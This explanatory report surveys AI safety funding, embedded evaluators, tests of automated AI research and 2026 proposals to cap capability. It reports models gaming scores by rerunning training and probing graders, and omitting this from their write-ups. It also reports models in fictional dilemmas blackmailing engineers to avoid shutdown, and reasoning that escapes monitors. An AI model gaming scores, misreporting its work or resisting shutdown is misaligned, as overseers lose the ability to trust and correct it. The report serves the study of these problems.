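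A guardrail can be less useful than the agent, but it must be able to interpret the agent's actions, which gets harder as agents improve. It must also raise few false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten are dangerous. A guardrail that catches 99 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless ones would stop about ten dangerous actions and a thousand harmless ones. The company would be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking actions to avoid losing a thousand useful ones a day.

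LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute (Waters, 2025, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). Bengio expected that to last about 18 months, until roughly the end of 2026. The Gates Foundation later gave it a major grant. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. The full amount would be more than seven times its starting funds of about C$40 million, but the governments could pay less.

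LawZero said in its launch statement that it had become a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. With the new funding, two governments may supply most of its budget. Neither has publicly tried to steer its research, and having two may limit the influence of each.

By late 2026 LawZero had roughly doubled its original staff of 15 and had made its clearest progress on its safety argument and funding. Be Giant's November feature, *How to keep AI in check?*, describes Scientist AI as still in development. Nobody yet knows whether a system trained like Scientist AI can judge the work of the most capable agents.

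### Public grants for university research

The UK's AI Security Institute funds alignment research at other organisations through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. Amazon's cloud business also offered up to £5 million of computing. The institute's researchers advise the people it funds.

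The institute asks for research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, even if they try to, and how to build systems that won't attempt them. It invited proposals from fields that AI companies seldom hire from, including complexity theory, game theory, cryptography and cognitive science, as well as from researchers who run experiments on models.

Debate between AI systems is one problem a complexity theorist might help with. Suppose one system defends a false claim with an argument of a thousand steps, only one of which is wrong. The opposing system may be able to tell that the conclusion is false without being able to find the bad step, and a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Theorists can look for rules of debate under which an honest system can win without locating the flaw. Such rules would matter most for systems that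 people cannot supervise unaided, so this research belongs to the direct approach. It needs very little computing power, so a public fund can support it fairly cheaply.

Such grants give universities time and freedom. A mathematician can spend two years on a proof that no product needs, publish it without a company's permission, and then go back to other work. The institute can also divide a large problem among people who would otherwise never have met.

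The amounts are still small. Grants to the first 60 projects must have averaged less than £450,000, because the £27 million fund also had to cover a planned second round. One donor gave Resolution more than four times the whole fund. Amazon's £5 million of computing, shared among all the projects, would have paid for less than half a day of OpenAI's experiments at the $5 billion to $6 billion a year that Patel cited.

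University researchers can download openly released models and study their internal workings, but more grant money would not entitle them to the weights, training data or unfinished versions of the leading companies' models. A professor who wants to know how a particular stage of training changed one of those models has to ask the company.

Pay is another obstacle. A British university typically pays a researcher with a recent doctorate £40,000 to £50,000 a year, while AI companies offer several times as much, plus shares. Grants can let universities hire more people at university salaries, but seldom let them match a company's offer. Experienced theorists who like academic life may stay anyway. Engineers who can run large experiments are harder to keep, so public grants will probably do more for theory than for research on the newest models.

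The fund, though public, also has ties to the AI industry. Anthropic was among its first supporters, and Microsoft and OpenAI joined later. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The institute chooses the projects, and a company that contributes to a shared fund has much less influence over a project than one that employs the researcher. Still, the fund would be noticeably smaller without company contributions.

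### Donors and customers

Donors can support work that has no customers, as they did at MIRI for two decades, but a nonprofit with few donors is vulnerable if one leaves. If it has four equal donors, it loses a quarter of its budget, and if it has only one, it may have to close. A company with a million customers can ignore any one of them, but they all want useful products, so together they push its research in much the same direction every year. A donor's interests may be narrower and may change more easily, but they can include a problem that no customer will pay to solve for a decade.

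METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, shows how quickly donors can expand a field once they are worried. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) asked for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work for the coming year. By August 2026, it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. A university would find it hard to grow that quickly, and a government agency would find it even harder.

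Philanthropic and commercial money also partly overlap. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortunes support Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, also invested in that round. Three of LawZero's four named launch donors therefore had links to a company whose agents Scientist AI might one day have to block. Bengio still urged that company's employees to leave. But because of such links, a fall in the value of AI companies could shrink their safety teams and the charities that check them at the same time.

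### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has access similar to an employee's inside an AI company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and several companies pledged to work with outside evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

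Anthropic has given a team of six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Embedded evaluators can also watch a model develop during training and talk directly to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

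OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment, but companies give it access and free use of models. | METR takes no payment. The other three may have different terms. |
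| What can they see? | Most of what Anthropic's own risk team can see | What falls within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| What can the company hold back? | It can require redactions but cannot veto a report. | It can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. |
| Can it withdraw access? | Yes, because the arrangement is voluntary | Yes, by ending the agreements or not renewing them |

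Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot silence the evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

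Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. American banks pay for much of their supervision through compulsory fees but cannot choose or dismiss their supervisors, whereas AI companies can do both with their evaluators. A similar levy on AI companies would give evaluators a steady income without making them depend on any one company's goodwill, though governments would first have to decide which evaluators qualified.

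METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* makes clear. But it still needs access, and a harsh report might lead companies to give it less. There is some evidence against this. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. Companies have also let METR look for weaknesses. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring early in 2026, and another did the same at OpenAI in the autumn with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.

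Other evaluators may have a larger financial stake. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic lists the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic was an early investor in Goodfire, which is now assessing Anthropic's main rival.

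Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators also learn a lot from talking with company staff. OpenAI may have made those conversations more guarded by dismissing three safety researchers, one of whom linked his dismissal to his contact with METR.

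### What METR learned from Anthropic's private reports

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of a long internal report on the risks from its models. The *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other precautions would probably limit the damage from lesser misalignment.

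METR read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had begun before the new arrangement, so they had no employee-like access, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

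The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

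A reader of the public report could have reached the same overall conclusion for the wrong reason. If the models are safe because they are well aligned, the next generation may be safe too, but if they are safe because they are weak, Anthropic would need a new argument for each more capable model. Direct researchers have long said something similar about good results from current systems, but here the point comes from people who had read one company's private evidence.

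Two further reviews, on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report described the speed-up as significant but not yet a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, a question to which the words omitted from the public report were relevant.

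METR had much fuller access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but published much less of the evidence. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a respectable reason when the subject is how to do AI research faster. But an evaluator with wider access may be able to show the public less, because the most revealing evidence is often the most useful to a rival.

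Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Accountants can audit a company because they agree on how to measure profit, but there are no agreed methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score may show only that training taught the model to pass the test. While the methods are disputed, other researchers need to see the evidence so they can debate what it means. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, similarly said that repeatable tests matter as well as access, and nobody can repeat a test whose details are secret.

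On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. She praised Anthropic's work with the AI Security Institute but did not offer to let the institute check the evidence on Parliament's behalf.

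## Automated safety research and proposed limits on capability, 2026

In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research as well as a human expert. By 2026 AI companies were giving their systems a good deal of research work. The *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects the agents also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In 2026 several groups tested how much of the work AI systems could do without people.

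### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a language-model training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access. Epoch then compared any improvement with the one in a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. That paper was on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

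On a generous count, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement. But its method made training significantly slower, and some of the gain came from tricks outside the task. After Epoch adjusted for both, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

When Fable 5 and Sol stopped making progress, both repeated almost identical training runs, so that luck could make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them. Anyone who used these models for research would have to check every result.

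The paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the method without mentioning its source, and scored higher than any other model but lower than the original method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and stopped after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble both making a known idea work and finding a new one.

The test is demanding because it compares the models with a single successful paper, and many human projects also fail. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same 3,000 hours and measure how often they matched that paper.

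### Six days with an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a different design, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. One paper, from a team that included AISI researchers, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

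For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and full web access. It did all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault it met, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the human researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with ideas similar to the human researchers' first ideas, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

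The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the flawed design. If AI systems can judge research better than they can do it, developers could use the reviews to train them to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish that they are better judges, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

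Unlike Epoch, they found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, so their main failing was poor judgement about what the evidence showed.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. But the results were similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. They plan to run such tests regularly, according to a companion post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The results could change quickly. When an Epoch researcher first tried to hand over his own job, AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the best models averaged 65 per cent on a wider set of Epoch's regular work. That figure is an average score on a marking scheme, though, and a report that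 meets two-thirds of the requirements may still be unusable.

### Anthropic tests its models on alignment problems

Anthropic tested AI systems on alignment research, choosing problems on which software could score the results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Jan Leike, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem that OpenAI's team had studied in 2023: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Both studies measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 1 if the strong model does as well as one trained on correct answers.

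Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The comparison overstates the agents' ability, because they could submit unlimited answers and see the score each time. They also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Some agents changed their answer to a single question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked and ignored the weak teacher.

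The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but the agents had experimented on very small models. When the researchers tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems, the gain was half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

In August Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a broader test. They asked agents to reduce ten known faults in small, openly available models, including deception, flattery and a willingness to help with harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

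share closed = (new result − old result) / (1 − old result).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A method that doesn't improve one of the benchmarks therefore scores zero overall, whereas an ordinary average would let it make up for that failure by doing very well on the others.

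The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements held on a benchmark the agents had not seen, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all of the conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the fault. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues had collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. The comparison favored the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150.

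The improvements may have made the models worse at following instructions. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. The check meant to reject harmful methods could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score, but none of those attempts became a reported result.

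Chen and colleagues then tried something close to one step of Leike's old plan, in which each AI system helps align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only faults people had thought to look for.

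Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Another version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better.

### What a proof checker makes possible

During the same year, AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read carefully, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. Two months earlier,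 according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

With a proof checker, people can use an AI system's work without trusting the system. If 9,999 of 10,000 attempts are wrong, the checker rejects them and nobody is harmed. This holds even if the system was careless or trying to deceive, provided the checker works and the theorem is the one people wanted. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, but nobody has an equally precise statement of what it would mean for a superintelligence to be safe.

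Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if people can verify success and experts reliably agree about it, and "fuzzy" otherwise. Alignment research includes both kinds. An agent can write the code for an honesty test and check that it runs, but somebody must still decide how much the result reveals about a model with real power. Somebody must also combine the results of many such tests into an overall judgement, which is harder than it looks because the tests may share assumptions.

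Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company begins with even odds that a model has hidden aims. Ten studies then give reassuring results, each of which is twice as likely if the model has no hidden aims. If the studies are independent, the odds against hidden aims rise to 1,024 to 1. If they share a method so completely that one result guarantees the other nine, they count as a single study, and the odds are only 2 to 1, which leaves a one-in-three chance of hidden aims. The company could wrongly treat the studies as independent even if every study were correct, and this would be an easy mistake to make if copies of the same AI system had carried out all ten.

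Capability research includes fuzzy tasks too, but developers can usually test the result by using it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives the example of training an AI to make money, first in a pretend trading account, then in a real one, and finally by running a company. Each step risks more, but a reckless developer could learn from all of them. The equivalent last step in alignment is to give a system a real chance to take control and see whether it does.

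Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argues that AI systems good at alignment experiments could do a huge amount to test oversight methods, study how training generalises and look for scheming. People could then use the improved methods to check the systems' fuzzier work. Anthropic's two tests make the first half of this argument more plausible, since agents ran useful experiments cheaply. The second half depends on whether methods that pass experiments on known faults also catch unknown ones. Chen and colleagues concede that their agents have nothing to work on when a fault has no benchmark.

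A clear score is not enough either. Epoch's task had one, and both models ended up inflating it.

### The case for people and AI doing research together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta, argue that developers should build AI systems designed to do research with people and give up the goal of AI that improves itself without them. Developers would create benchmarks for how well a model helps people choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors, then train models to do better on those benchmarks, as they have done with coding.

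They expect this to be faster than full automation because people and AI systems are good at different things. They also think it would be safer, because people could steer the research at every stage and would learn from it.

The tests by Kirgis and colleagues support the first claim for open-ended research. Their agents could do the engineering but did not know when the evidence was good enough, and an experienced researcher could have helped with that. The evidence for the claim is weaker on problems with a clear score. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so human guidance made little difference once people had chosen the faults and the benchmarks.

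Companies will also be tempted to leave people out to save money. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more kinds of work. The safety argument would then weaken as AI improved, since people can steer research only if they understand it well enough to know where it is going.

### Which safety training carries over

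The incremental approach also needs safety training to work in untested situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a fault that Anthropic had described a year earlier. In fictional dilemmas, models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid shutdown.

Training a model on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved its score on that test, but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Some training that looked less like the test worked better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

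This is encouraging, because a model that learned only to recognise the test could not have improved in this way. The experiments also show how a company could wrongly conclude that it had fixed a fault, as Anthropic would have done if it had trained on test-like cases and looked only at the test. But the experiments did not involve a leap in ability, so they cannot show whether the better kind of training would still work after the change that Soares expects.

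Seven months later, Jack Lindsey gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training can carry over, but Lindsey's account suggests that developers cannot yet rely on this.

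Lindsey also announced that the team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks fully, which had proved difficult. It would concentrate on safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. One promising method translates a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

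This is a reasonable choice if powerful systems may arrive soon, but it leaves a gap in the plans Anthropic and Hubinger had described. They had hoped to look inside a model to tell whether it was aligned or only pretending to be. An imperfect tool can catch many faults in current models, but to rule out pretence, a company also has to know what the tool misses.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to monitor it, as models do more reasoning without writing it down. It also finds that no other method can yet fully replace this one.

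### Proposals to slow development or cap ability

Safeguards may therefore be getting harder to test just as capability research speeds up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. AISI warns that progress this fast could outpace people's ability to assess risks and develop and test safeguards.

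Two proposals on 30 November 2026 were meant to prevent this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one, so that people had time to examine it first. Amodei does not support a general pause.

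Anthropic also unilaterally delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capability research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its rivals have not stopped. A legal requirement could have a larger effect because it would also apply to those rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

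Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on AI's capability instead of a fixed wait. Companies would agree on how far AI could exceed human ability, and would go past each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Slow progress on safety would therefore lead to a longer wait. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

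Such limits require a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage and gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words or parts of words that actually come next. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If the model gives each correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because companies can calculate it for any language model without depending on a particular set of exam questions.

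Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of models' capabilities and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which is a serious problem because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at coding or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that reached the perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable this way.

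Both proposals would require somebody to decide whether safeguards were adequate, which is the kind of fuzzy judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. There is still a good argument for a limit. When METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, its main reason was that they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A limit on capability would keep that reason valid while researchers looked for a better one.

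### Who should give up computing power for safety research

Slower development helps more if companies use the extra time for safety research, which needs computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether that power should come from customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single company during the 18 months between automating coding and building AI that outperforms the top human experts. The shares for capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i) must satisfy

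x + s + i = 1.

At the start, capability research gets 50 per cent, safety research 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent. Gan assumes these shares and makes several other assumptions:

- Total computing power doubles every six months.
- The speed of capability research depends on the square root of the computing power it gets. Halving its share reduces its speed to about 71 per cent and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months.
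- Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by about a fifth.
- Some danger comes from each increase in ability, and some from each month spent at a given level. Slower progress therefore allows more time to learn but also prolongs the exposure.
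- A regulator limits customers' loss to 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received during the 18 months. No stage of progress may arrive more than 12 months late.
- The danger ends once the company has built the final system, if people still control it.

If the extra safety research comes out of customers' share at a constant rate, that share falls from 45 to 35.2 per cent and the share for safety research rises from 5 to 14.8 per cent. Capability research keeps its 50 per cent, so the change does not delay new capabilities.

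Taking computing power from capability research would give safety researchers more time before each new level of ability. But it would also delay the end of capability research, when the company could use the freed computing power for customers. Gan's main result is that the best source of computing power for extra safety research depends on how much of the freed power customers could use. If customers would end up with more than 63.5 per cent of the total, the extra power should come from their share. If they would end up with less, some should also come from capability research. In Gan's two main cases, customers end up with 95 per cent, because they can use everything that is freed, or 45 per cent, because they can use none of it.

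In the model, it is also better to do more of the safety research early, because early knowledge reduces danger for longer. With this timing, customer-funded safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 per cent in another.

The model calculates what would follow from Gan's assumptions, so these percentages do not estimate the real danger. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and added the 25 per cent as a lower-risk case. Gan also chose how productive safety research would be, by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75 per cent risk to 40 per cent.

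The answer about funding depends less on them. The probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H),

where H is the total danger over the period. In the first scenario H falls from 1.39 to 0.71, and in the second from 0.29 to 0.15, so it falls by nearly half either way. The 63.5 per cent threshold is the same in both. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore still agree about who should pay.

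They would have to agree on how companies now use their computing power. Gan finds that if capability research takes more than about 64 per cent of a company's computing power, slowing it should be worthwhile even if customers could use all the computing power freed. According to Gan, one leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the company should slow its capability research.

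Gan assumes that more computing power reliably produces more safety knowledge. Anthropic's automated researchers make this plausible for faults that have a benchmark, but nobody has shown it for faults that people do not know how to measure. A regulator would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research. Christiano's work on human feedback would have been hard to classify, since it began as an alignment experiment and later helped make ChatGPT a successful product.
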